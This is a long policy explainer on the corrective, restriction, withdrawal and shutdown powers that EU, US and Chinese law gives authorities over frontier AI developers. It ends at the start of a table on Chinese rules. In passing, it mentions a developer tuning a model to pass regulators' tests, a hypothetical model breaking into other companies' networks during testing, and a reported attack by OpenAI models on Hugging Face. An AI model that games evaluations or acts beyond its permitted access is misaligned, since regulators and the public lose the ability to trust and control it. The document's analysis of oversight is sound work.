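# What governments can order frontier AI developers to do: corrective, restriction and withdrawal powers in enacted and proposed laws

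## Kinds of order, and seven questions to ask of each law

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They write text and code, answer questions on most subjects and increasingly operate other software for users. A few companies train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States. Since 2023, the European Union, China and several US states have adopted rules for companies that develop such models, and members of the US Congress have introduced bills to add federal rules.

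Much of the law on frontier AI requires developers to take precautions. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), for example, a large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state. Other provisions apply once something has gone wrong with a model, or looks likely to. Some let a public authority order the developer to repair the model, limit its use, take it off the market or turn it off. Others only let the authority ask a court for such an order, or collect a penalty afterwards.

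### From a request for documents to a halt in training

The mildest thing an authority can demand is information. *Article 91* of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive body, request documents and information from developers. Such a request doesn't change the model, but most of the stronger measures depend on it, because an agency can hardly judge a model that only its developer has examined.

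A corrective order tells the developer to bring a model, service or practice into line with the law, for example by writing missing technical documentation that the law requires. An order to add safeguards can go further by requiring something that no rule had spelled out, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may request steps toward compliance where "necessary and appropriate", but may request measures against a risk only after an evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level, meaning a large-scale risk that comes with the most capable models.

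Stronger orders reduce the supply of the model itself. Suppose a developer offers a model through a public chatbot and has also licensed copies to fifty banks, which run them on their own computers. A restriction might bar the chatbot from some countries or from browsing the web. A suspension would take the chatbot offline for a month. A withdrawal would stop the developer from licensing copies to more banks, but the fifty would keep theirs. A recall would require the developer to get those fifty copies back or have them disabled. A shutdown would stop the model on every machine the developer controls, including those its own staff use.

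In EU law, the European Commission's *Article 3* defines withdrawal as measures to keep a product in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recall as measures to get it back, take it out of service or disable it. The 2026 amendments left both definitions unchanged, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*. Both definitions concern an "AI system", the finished product, whereas Article 93 applies the same two terms to a model, so a lawyer has to extend the definitions by analogy. For a model that runs only on the developer's own servers, the distinction nearly disappears, because turning off the service ends both new supply and existing use.

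American proposals add two steps. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a duty on developers to be able to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down". Throttling, which means slowing a model, is the lightest of the three. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) summarizes a different bill that extends suspension to a model's development, which would include a halt to training.

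The ranking from mild to severe is rough. Restricting a chatbot that a hundred million people use could do more economic damage than recalling a specialised model with three customers. Customers lose nothing on the day a halt in training takes effect, even though it sounds like the most drastic measure.

### Administrative orders, injunctions and fines

An agency issues an administrative order on its own authority, and the order binds the developer without a prior court ruling. For example, the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's use after finding in writing that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

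An injunction is a court order, and the authority has to sue to get it. Suppose a state attorney general, the state's chief lawyer, concludes that a developer is about to release a model without a risk assessment that state law requires, but the statute gives the attorney general no power to issue orders. The attorney general has to file a complaint with evidence and ask a judge to forbid the release. The judge can act within days if the danger looks pressing, but the developer may release the model until the judge forbids it.

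Administrative orders and injunctions differ in who has to go to court and what happens to the model in the meantime. A developer that objects to an administrative order normally has to obey it while it sues, unless the court puts the order on hold. If the authority needs an injunction, it has to go to court itself, and delay favours the developer. A single case can involve both. PolicyRisk's *HR 9925*, a third-party summary of a federal bill with emergency orders, describes the US Attorney General suing in the federal district court in Washington to enforce orders that the Secretary of Commerce has already made. An agency may therefore still need a judge if a developer refuses to comply, but the dispute is then about enforcing an existing order.

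A fine does not in itself take a product off the market or change how it works. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists the power to order corrective measures separately from the power to fine, among the powers that the Commission gained over developers of general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. Soares also reports that the Commission announced that it would fine Google €890 million for breaching the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the biggest online platforms.

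Fines can also be used to enforce an order. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from Representatives Lieu and Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security fine a developer up to $2 million a day for failing to meet the kill-switch requirement. Defying a shutdown order would cost up to $20 million a day. Because a daily penalty grows until the developer complies, it gives the developer a financial reason to comply quickly.

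### Training, internal use, hosted release, released weights

A law's definitions determine when in a model's life an order can take effect. The first stage is training, when the developer's computers spend weeks or months adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to what a user types. An order at this stage pauses the training run or forbids the next one.

A company can start using a model internally before training has finished and continue for as long as it likes. Employees use the model to write code, run experiments and test the model itself, and outsiders may not know it exists. California's legislators addressed this by requiring large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

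Most commercial models then reach the public as a hosted service. The developer keeps the weights on servers it owns or rents, and customers send requests through an app or an API (an interface for other companies' software). Orders are easiest to carry out at this stage because the developer can directly cut off a user, a country or a feature.

Some developers instead release the weights for anyone to download, and an order to the developer cannot reach the copies other people hold. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists releasing a model's weights among the changes that can count as a "substantial modification" and so require a new assessment of catastrophic risk.

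Statutes seldom name these stages. They use words such as "deploy" or "place on the market", and the same word can mean different things in different statutes. California's statute defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, excluding third parties who receive it mainly to develop or evaluate it. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act, which the New York State Senate has since replaced, also counted the developer's own use of the model, except use reasonably necessary for training, evaluation or legal compliance. An order to stop deploying a model would therefore have restricted the company's internal use under the earlier New York wording, but would not under California's.

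The EU's phrase is "placing on the market", meaning first supply in the EU. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for general-purpose models interprets the phrase to include APIs, downloads, cloud services and integration into applications. On this interpretation, it also includes internal use if a company relies on the model for processes essential to a product or service for others, or if the use affects the rights of people in the EU. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models in research, development or prototyping before they come to market, so it is harder to determine whether the Act applies to a model still in training than to one on sale.

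### Why legislators count computing power

Before asking what an authority can order, one has to know which models the law covers. Nobody knows how dangerous a model is until someone has tested it, so many legislators define coverage by the amount of arithmetic used to train the model. This total is called training compute and is counted in floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication.

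Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip that developers have used widely for AI training, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, a training run of 10^25 operations would keep roughly 1,000 such chips busy for a year, and a run of 10^26 would need roughly 10,000.

Heim and Koessler give several reasons for using training compute as the measure. More compute tends to produce a more capable model, and more capable models can do more harm through misuse or malfunction. Compute is easy to calculate, and a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. Cloud companies that rent out the chips can check the figure without seeing trade secrets. A developer that cuts its compute to escape the rules will usually end up with a weaker model. Because compute costs money,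 a high threshold mostly spares small companies.

Heim and Koessler also concede that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, because some large models are harmless, some small ones are not, and better training methods keep lowering the compute needed for a given level of ability. According to estimates they cite, work done after the main training run can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in compute would, while fine-tuning, one common form of such work, usually added only about 1% to the operation count in 2024. Partly for that reason, they would leave fine-tuning out of the total, whereas California's and the EU's legislators count it. Neither approach fully captures the gain, because a small increase in the count can greatly improve what a model can do.

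The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations, which the European Commission explains as a way to capture the most advanced models. The figure was unchanged in the consolidated text of July 27, 2026, in the Commission's *Article 51*. The law presumes that a model above the threshold has "high-impact capabilities" and classes it as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. The developer may argue that its model does not belong in this class, and the Commission may include a model below the threshold.

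American legislators have mostly chosen a training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations. It appears in California's SB 53, the New York State Senate's amended RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act. It also appeared in SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, which added a second condition of a training cost above $100 million, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. The AI Kill Switch Act would use only financial thresholds, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. It would cover companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue from a model whose training compute cost more than $100 million.

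A tenfold difference in a compute threshold greatly changes how many models exceed it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites an estimate that in April 2025 about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10^25 operations and only two exceeded 10^26. Its median forecast for the end of 2028 was 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26, with wide margins on both. Such growth would create pressure to change any fixed threshold. The EU Act requires the Commission to amend the Act's threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the American threshold but not lower it, even if better methods made smaller training runs dangerous.

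Crossing a compute threshold does not by itself justify an order. Heim and Koessler argue that regulators should use compute as a first filter to decide which models to examine, and that closer evidence about a model should determine what its developer must do. The laws differ in what evidence they require before an authority can act.

### Seven questions

The same seven questions apply to every law and bill on the subject:

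1. Who gives the order? It may be a minister, a specialist agency or a judge, and if it is a judge, it matters who may sue.
2. What is the trigger? A law may require proof that the developer broke a rule, or a finding that the model is dangerous whether or not anyone broke one. The bar can be high. For both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, a catastrophic risk involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
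3. What can the authority order? Some laws cover most of the range from documents to shutdown, and others allow a single measure.
4. Which stages does the order reach: training, internal use, hosted service or released weights?
5. How fast can it take effect? Notice periods, hearings and written findings all take time, and an emergency order may lapse after a fixed number of days.
6. How can the developer challenge it? The developer may get a hearing before the order or only afterwards, and the order may or may not stay in force while a court considers the case.
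7. What does disobedience cost? The answer may be a single fine, a daily penalty, a share of the company's worldwide revenue or, for individuals, prison.

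## The European Union: the Commission's powers over general-purpose models

Article 88 of the AI Act gives the European Commission exclusive power to supervise the companies that develop general-purpose models, so only the Commission can use the Act to demand changes to a model itself. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and confirms this exclusive power in its preamble. The Commission does the work through its AI Office, which it created to carry out the Act. National authorities still supervise many AI systems, and a data protection authority can restrict a chatbot under privacy law, as Italy's has done.

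Model developers' duties began to apply in August 2025, a year before the Commission gained its powers to enforce them. Few cases exist yet, so most answers about how those powers work depend on the wording of the law.

### Alerts, information requests and evaluations

A case can start with a warning from outside the Commission. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* describes a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office, and ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026) gives their terms as two years. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. The alert must name a contact at the developer and give the facts and the panel's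 reasons. The Commission doesn't have to act on an alert, but it may use its powers to look into the matter after informing the European Artificial Intelligence Board, on which the member states sit.

Companies that build products on someone else's model can also complain to the AI Office under Article 89. According to Mondaq, a well-supported complaint can give the Office the facts it needs to open an inquiry. The Commission can also open an inquiry without an alert or a complaint.

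The usual first step is a request for information under Article 91, which can cover anything the Commission needs to judge whether a developer complies with the Act. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, set a deadline and mention the fines for false or incomplete answers. The developer must reply, and although its lawyers may do so on its behalf, it remains responsible for what they send. The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to make such a request when the panel needs the information for its own work.

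Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model on two grounds, after consulting the Board. It can check whether the developer complies with the Act if the developer's answers under Article 91 were insufficient. It can also investigate the systemic risks of a model in the systemic-risk class. The Act doesn't require the Office to request documents before this second kind of evaluation, so in an urgent case it could begin testing as soon as it has consulted the Board.

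Evaluators who test a model through the same API as paying customers see it with all its filters in place, and can't easily tell whether the model is safe or the filters are hiding a problem. Article 92 mentions access through APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the detailed procedure, also lets the Commission ask for the model weights, access to the computers that host the model, tools to inspect and change the system's state while it runs, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do, so far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require it. Otherwise a developer could study the tests and adjust the model to pass them.

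The Commission can appoint outside experts to do this work. They must be independent of every developer, and the Commission reviews their contracts and other ties over at least the previous 12 months. A developer may object to an expert in writing but cannot veto the appointment. The Commission can choose experts from a standing list, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly, which saves time.

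Before it requests information, access or measures, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. Before an evaluation, the Office can use the dialogue to ask about internal testing, safeguards and procedures. The Office can skip the dialogue at any stage, so a developer can't insist on one to delay the next step.

### The three points of Article 93(1)

If an inquiry finds a problem, the Commission can request measures under Article 93. The article's first paragraph has three points, with different conditions.

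Point (a) covers measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 54 requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. Point (a) doesn't mention Article 55, which contains the extra duties for models with systemic risk: testing the model, assessing and reducing the risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from theft. So the Commission can use point (a) against a developer that has no copyright policy, but apparently not against one that has skipped its safety tests. It can fine the second developer for breaching Article 55, but it has to use one of the other two points to order that developer to make the model safer.

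Point (b) covers "mitigation measures", such as a stronger filter against requests for malware or a limit on what the model can do without human approval. The Commission can require these without showing that the developer broke any rule, but only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. This standard requires less than proof that harm will follow, and "substantiated" presumably means that the evaluators have test results or similar evidence. The evaluation is the slow part, because the Office has to consult the Board, decide what access it needs, give the developer time to provide it and then run the tests. The Act sets no time limit for any of this.

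Under point (c), the Commission may request that a developer "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". These are the most severe measures in Article 93. Unlike the other two points, point (c) does not refer to a specific obligation or finding. Its only explicit condition is the paragraph's opening phrase, "where necessary and appropriate", which applies to all three points.

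EU courts already require the Commission's measures to be proportionate, which means that a measure must suit its aim, go no further than the aim requires and impose no excessive burden. The words "necessary and appropriate" add much the same requirement to the article. To withdraw a model, the Commission would have to explain why restricting certain users or features would not be enough.

It is harder to determine what a withdrawal must be necessary for. On one interpretation, point (c) is a separate power that the Commission may use for any purpose of the Act without an evaluation. The drafting supports this view, because point (b) requires an evaluation and point (c) does not. On a narrower interpretation, point (c) only lists the strongest means of pursuing the aims of points (a) and (b), so the Commission would need either a breach of Article 53 or 54 or an evaluation that raised serious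 concern. This avoids the odd result that the Commission would need more evidence to request a new filter than to take the whole model off the market.

Practitioners usually describe restriction and withdrawal as a last resort. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) places them at the extreme end of a sequence of responses to non-compliance or serious systemic risk, and Mondaq expects restrictions "in serious cases". Neither cites a provision that says so. The best argument for the wider interpretation is practical. If a developer refuses to let the evaluators in, no evaluation can raise a concern, so the Commission can't use point (b). If point (c) also depended on an evaluation, the developer could block every safety measure by breaking the law a second time. The Commission could fine it, but the model would stay on sale. A court would probably accept a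 withdrawal without an evaluation in that situation, but would probably be much stricter if the Commission had simply not tested a cooperative developer's model.

### Whether a request binds

Article 93 lets the Commission "request" measures from a developer, which sounds voluntary. Articles 91 and 92 also use the word, but both add that the developer "shall" supply the information or access. Article 93 has no such sentence. The omission matters less because Article 101 lists failure to comply with a measure requested under Article 93 as a separate ground for a fine. A developer can therefore be in breach simply by ignoring the request, even if it has followed every other rule.

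The European Commission's FAQ *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* refers to "requiring risk mitigation measures" but to "requesting" a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The difference probably has no legal effect, since Article 93 uses the same verb for all three points and Article 101 attaches the same fine to each.

A request under Article 93 is therefore best understood as an administrative order with weak enforcement. If the developer refuses, Section 5 of the Act's enforcement chapter, which contains the powers over models, doesn't let the Commission carry out the measure itself, for example by blocking the API or seizing servers. The Commission can only start proceedings for a fine.

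### Commitments and fines

The developer of a model with systemic risk can avoid a formal request by offering, during the structured dialogue, to take measures against that risk. The Commission may then make the offer binding by decision and declare that there are no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies often end an investigation by promising to change their conduct without admitting an infringement. This saves both sides time, and the Commission gets a measure in place without having to win an argument about point (b), while the developer helps to write it.

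The Commission may reopen the proceedings if the developer breaks its commitments, if the commitments turn out not to work, if the developer gave misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. But Article 101 doesn't list breach of a binding commitment as a ground for a fine. The Commission would have to fine the developer for an underlying infringement, or request a measure under Article 93 and fine the developer for not complying with it.

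The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same ceiling applies whether the developer breaches the Act's duties, fails to answer a request for information or answers it misleadingly, ignores a measure the Commission has requested, or refuses access. The consolidated text of Article 101 does not contain the lower ceiling of 1% that Christoph gives for refusing information or access. Christoph estimates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and it must consider how serious the conduct was and how long it lasted.

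Before it imposes a fine, the Commission sends the developer its preliminary findings. The developer has at least 21 days to respond in writing, in no more than 50 pages. The original draft would have allowed as little as 14 days, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The developer may also see the Commission's file, with protections for other companies' business secrets. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Each step in an investigation restarts this period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time when a case is before the EU courts.

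These rules punish a developer after the event and don't work well as pressure in an emergency. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment", or daily penalty, in a sentence about how to set amounts, but it gives the Commission power to impose only fines. A developer that refuses to withdraw a model faces a fine with a known maximum, perhaps a year or more later. If the refusal continued, the Commission could presumably bring a second case, but it would have to send new findings and hear the developer again.

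### Interim measures

Article 5 of the Commission's implementing regulation lets it order interim measures before it opens proceedings for a fine, if the case is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. These measures include "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The regulation entered into force on August 10, 2026, eight days after the main powers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The March 2026 draft already contained interim measures.

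The Commission must make a "prima facie finding of an infringement", meaning that on a first look at the evidence the developer seems to have broken the Act. It doesn't need an evaluation or the Board's consent. It acts by decision, and the regulation uses the verb "order" rather than "request", so the order is clearly binding. It has no maximum duration.

The infringement requirement is the weak point, because a model can be dangerous even when its developer has followed the rules. Suppose a developer has done all its tests, reported honestly and taken reasonable precautions, and a new attack then shows that its model can disable hospital computers. The Commission would struggle to find an infringement, although the danger is as great as if the developer had skipped its tests, which would be an easy case. The Commission might argue that the developer has failed in its continuing duty under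 Article 55 to reduce systemic risks. If that argument failed, it would have to rely on Article 93 again.

A developer could also challenge the Commission's power to order interim measures, because the AI Act contains no provision on such measures against model developers. The Commission adopted the regulation under two articles that let it set out "detailed arrangements" for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine, along with safeguards for developers in those proceedings. A power to keep a product off the market is arguably more than a detail of procedure. The EU's legislators put the Commission's equivalent power over large online platforms in the Digital Services Act itself, in similar words, and made defying an interim order a ground for a fine. Article 101 of the AI Act contains no such ground. Unless the Commission can treat an interim order as a measure under Article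 93, it would have to fine a developer that disobeyed one for the original infringement.

The Commission could reasonably argue that Article 93(1)(c) already lets it keep a model off the market, and that the regulation only says how it may do so quickly. It could cite *Camera Care* (1980), in which the Court of Justice accepted that the Commission could order interim measures in competition cases, although the regulation then in force didn't mention them, because its power to end infringements might otherwise be used too late. No court has ruled on this argument under the AI Act.

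### Hearings and judicial review

Developers also have general procedural rights. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces the provision, which applies Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance (the policing of products by authorities) to developers of general-purpose models. Under Article 18, an authority must give exact reasons for a measure and tell the company how to challenge it. Before acting, it must give the company at least ten working days to respond. In urgent cases, it may act first, but must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure.

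The Commission must wait about two weeks after giving notice before it can make an ordinary withdrawal request. In an emergency it may not have to wait at all, and how quickly it can act then probably depends mainly on its evidence.

A developer that objects can sue in the EU's General Court and appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice. Under the EU treaties, companies can challenge Commission acts that have binding legal effects, normally within two months. A request under Article 93 should qualify because ignoring it is punishable, though the Commission might contest this if it had framed the request as an informal step. For fines, the Court has "unlimited jurisdiction" and may cancel, reduce or increase the amount. For a withdrawal, it reviews only legality, so it can annul the measure but not replace it with its own.

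A developer that sues can ask the Court's president to suspend the measure until the case is decided, but it must show that it has an arguable case and would otherwise suffer serious, irreparable harm. Lost revenue usually doesn't count as irreparable, because it can be compensated later. So if a developer obeys the order, its model will probably stay off the European market until the case ends.

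### Training, internal use and released weights

All these measures apply to models on the EU market, but the Act's definitions leave their scope less clear than one would expect. The definition of "placing on the market", as listed by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, covers the first supply of "an AI system or a general-purpose AI model". The European Commission's text, however, defines "withdrawal" and "recall" only for AI systems. A developer might therefore argue that the power to withdraw or recall a model under Article 93(1)(c) has no defined content. This argument would probably fail, because a court is unlikely to leave an express power without effect, but the court would still have to decide what recalling a model involves.

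A model is difficult to recall once its weights have been released. The Act defines recall as any measure "aiming to achieve" the return of a system or the end of its use, so a measure can count as a recall even if it fails. The developer of a downloadable model could take down its download page, tell known licensees to stop using it and publish a warning. Copies already downloaded would remain, and Article 93 gives the Commission no power over private users who keep running them.

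The measures are also limited to the EU market. The Act applies to developers that place models on that market, wherever they are based. A withdrawal under Article 93 ends supply in the EU, but the developer can still offer the model in the United States. Withdrawal does not apply to a model that was never offered in the EU.

Article 2(8) of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), the original AI Act, excludes from its scope research, testing and development on AI systems and models before they come to market, apart from testing in real-world conditions. The 2026 Omnibus did not change that paragraph. A developer must notify the Commission when it knows that it is developing one of the most advanced models, so the Commission may learn of a large model before release, but it has no power to stop the training run.

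Internal use is less clear-cut, because the Commission's guidelines treat some of it, such as use essential to a service for others, as placing the model on the market. Suppose a developer keeps its newest model in-house and uses it to write most of the code behind its public chatbot. The Commission could argue that the model has become essential to the chatbot service. The developer would reply that customers never use the model directly, and that using it to write software is development. If the Commission won, point (b) would be more useful than point (c), since there is no supply to withdraw. The Commission could, for example, ask the developer to limit the model's internet access or monitor what it does.

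The Act's preamble gives some support to both the Commission and the developer. In the version that the Future of Life Institute publishes, one sentence favours the Commission by providing that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations under this Regulation". The next sentence excludes models still in research or development, which favours the developer. A preamble helps courts interpret an EU law but can't override its articles, and here Article 2(8) favours the developer. The likely result is that the Commission can't act against an unreleased model that only researchers use, may be able to act against one that a public service depends on, and has its strongest case where the same model is also on sale.

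A company that withdraws a model from sale in the EU can keep using it internally. Point (c) of Article 93 covers supply on the market, and the article does not mention switching a model off. If the danger came from the company's own use, for instance because the model had started breaking into other companies' networks during tests, the Commission would have to rely on mitigation measures under point (b) and show that these can include limits on internal use.

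### Products built on the developer's own model

The Omnibus gave the AI Office a second set of powers, over products. Under the amended Article 75 of the AI Act, the Office alone supervises an AI system if the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. ChatGPT is an example, because OpenAI develops both the application and its underlying models. The Office also supervises AI systems that are, or are part of, the largest online platforms and search engines. There are exceptions for regulated products such as medical devices, for critical infrastructure, and for certain systems in policing, border control, finance and the courts.

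For these products, the Office has the powers of a national market surveillance authority, including those in Article 16(3) of the 2019 market surveillance regulation. That list includes bringing a product into compliance, preventing its sale, withdrawing or recalling it, and destroying it or otherwise making it inoperable. Making a product inoperable is the closest the EU's AI rules come to a shutdown order, but it applies to the product, so the developer could keep running the underlying model for other purposes.

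The Office can also send officials to a company's premises in the EU, where they may examine records, question staff and seal rooms. If national law requires a warrant, the Office must get one from a national judge. The judge may check that the inspection isn't arbitrary or excessive but may not review whether it is needed. Competition officials have long used these tools, but the Act contains nothing similar for models.

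| | The model | The developer's own product |
|---|---|---|
| Finding behind an order | Mitigation needs serious concern after an evaluation; withdrawal and recall have no stated finding | Generally, that the product or its provider breaches the Act |
| Strongest measure named | Recall | Recall, or making the product inoperable |
| Search of premises | No power of entry, only access to the model and its hosting infrastructure | Yes, in the EU |
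| Daily penalty | No | Yes, up to 5% of average daily turnover |
| Fine for breaking a binding commitment | Not a listed ground | Yes |
| Duty to publish decisions | None in Articles 93 and 101 | Yes, for commitments and findings of non-compliance |

The daily penalty makes the biggest difference. The maximum of "5 % of the average daily income or worldwide annual turnover" most naturally means 5% of one average day's turnover for each day of delay. A company with annual turnover of €36.5 billion has an average daily turnover of €100 million and would owe up to €5 million for each day of defiance. At the maximum rate, a company of any size would reach 3% of its annual turnover, the ceiling on a fine under Article 101, after 219 days. Beyond that point, defying an order about a product costs more than the maximum fine for defying a request about a model, and the developer of the product may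 have to pay an ordinary fine as well.

The Office has few rules to enforce against general chatbots as products. They must respect the Act's prohibitions, such as the one on manipulative techniques, and its transparency duties, such as telling people they are talking to a machine. The heavier requirements apply to systems in the Act's high-risk categories, and the Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, depending on the category. A chatbot that could help someone attack a power grid may therefore comply with every rule for products, in which case the Office would have to use its weaker powers over the model.

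The Omnibus also requires the Office to consult national authorities. Before the Office restricts, withdraws or recalls a product in a member state, it must notify the authority responsible for that market. If a national authority suspects that one of these products infringes the rules, it can ask the Office to look into it, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. Four months is a long time if the product is dangerous, although the Office can act sooner.

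### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office had been holding technical meetings with developers since 2025. In its FAQ, the Commission calls these meetings a "first tool of choice" and says the Office would continue and if anything intensify them after August 2. The formal powers are for cases in which the meetings aren't enough. Most of the developers concerned had signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that sets out ways to comply with the Act. Meta had not signed it, and X had signed only its safety and security chapter, as Soares reports.

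The first formal requests for information came within the month, though sources disagree about the day. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives August 24, 2026, and Mondaq gives August 29. Mätzler's law firm represents developers in the EU and had direct contact with the process, which supports his date, but the Office may have sent requests on more than one day.

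Mondaq describes two groups of requests. The first concerned safety and security, including independent testing of models and monitoring after release. The Commission didn't name the recipients, but Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. In the second, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they were complying with EU copyright rules. These companies had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in the informal meetings.

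Mätzler reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information", which is a little confusing. Under the Omnibus rules on products, a company may decline to answer a "simple request", although it can be fined for a misleading reply. Article 91 has no such category and requires a developer to supply what the Commission asks for, so a developer that took the title as permission not to answer would be taking a considerable risk.

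There is no public sign that the Commission had requested a measure under Article 93, ordered interim measures or fined a model developer by early December 2026. It may have used Article 93 without the public knowing, since it has no duty to publish such requests and a developer may prefer to comply quietly, but the withdrawal of a widely used model would be hard to miss.

Staffing helps explain the slow start. A Commission official told Soares in July that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an AI-risk nonprofit, said only about 35 work on enforcement. The Commission had asked for 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone. The compliance and safety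 teams total 72, and not all of them necessarily work on these models. The Omnibus added the supervision of products to the Office's work. It also requires the Office to have adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the money still depends on the annual budget.

### How boldly to use the powers

The argument for acting early is mostly that it would shape expectations. Before the powers took effect, researchers and civil-society groups urged the Commission's leaders in a letter to use them "with confidence and resolve". Touzet, whose organisation was among those behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She argued that the Office should concentrate its small staff on the few developers with the most capable models, perhaps beginning with cyber risks, rather than wait for a major incident. The Digital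 SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained that Europe had met the July attack by OpenAI's models on the company Hugging Face with "silence".

Christoph drew a similar lesson from the Digital Services Act. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months of the Act's duties taking effect for the largest platforms in August 2023, and later against TikTok, Meta and others. None of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, but he thought they still changed how platforms behaved, because companies saw that the Commission would ask questions and publish its findings. He therefore wanted the AI Office to send routine information requests to everyone who had signed the code, rather than wait for a failure. The August requests partly did this. He also warned against structured dialogues that end in vague assurances, because developers would conclude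 that the Office wants to avoid confrontation.

The comparison has limits, which Christoph partly concedes. The Commission's platform team had more staff and years of experience in competition enforcement. Asking a platform for its moderation records is also easier than testing whether a model could help design a pathogen, which requires secure facilities, scarce experts and tests that other scientists accept. If the Office requested a withdrawal based on a weak evaluation, the developer would have good grounds to sue, and a defeat in court could leave Article 93 narrowly interpreted for years.

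The Commission also has political reasons for caution. After it announced its fine against Google under the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", as Soares reports. Most frontier developers are American, and a request to withdraw one of their flagship models would be far more provocative than a fine. It would also cut European customers off from tools that many use for work.

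Caution is a good reason not to begin with a withdrawal, but a much weaker reason not to carry out evaluations. An evaluation needn't embarrass anyone or interrupt a service, and the Commission can't use point (b) without one. If the AI Office first tests a frontier model in an emergency, it will have to negotiate access, choose experts and work out its methods while the danger is present, and the developer will know far more about the model than the officials who have to decide what to do. Evaluating a few of the most capable models early, including those of developers that cooperate, would use scarce staff, but it would shorten the longest step between an alert and a mitigation order.

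## China: rectification and suspension of AI services

Chinese regulators have far more experience than the European Commission in making AI companies change their products. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, leads this work with the police, the industry ministry and other departments, and has offices in every province. The CAC can order a company to correct a chatbot by a deadline, which Chinese officials call rectification, and to stop the service if it doesn't comply. The CAC doesn't need a court's permission for either order.

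Most of these powers come from rules on online information, so they are easier to use against a service that produces unlawful content than against a dangerous unreleased model.

### One law and four sets of ministry rules

The Cybersecurity Law, which the national legislature passed in 2016, ranks highest. Under it and the laws on data and personal information, ministries have issued four sets of rules that deal with algorithms and AI more directly. The newest set covers AI companions and other services that imitate a person and offer continuing emotional contact. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes this set as a supplement to the older rules, so a company that runs a companion app has to comply with those as well.

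| | In force | Covers | Strongest order against a service | Highest fine it sets itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law | June 2017, amended January 2026 | Networks and network services | Closing the app, revoking the business licence | RMB 10 million |
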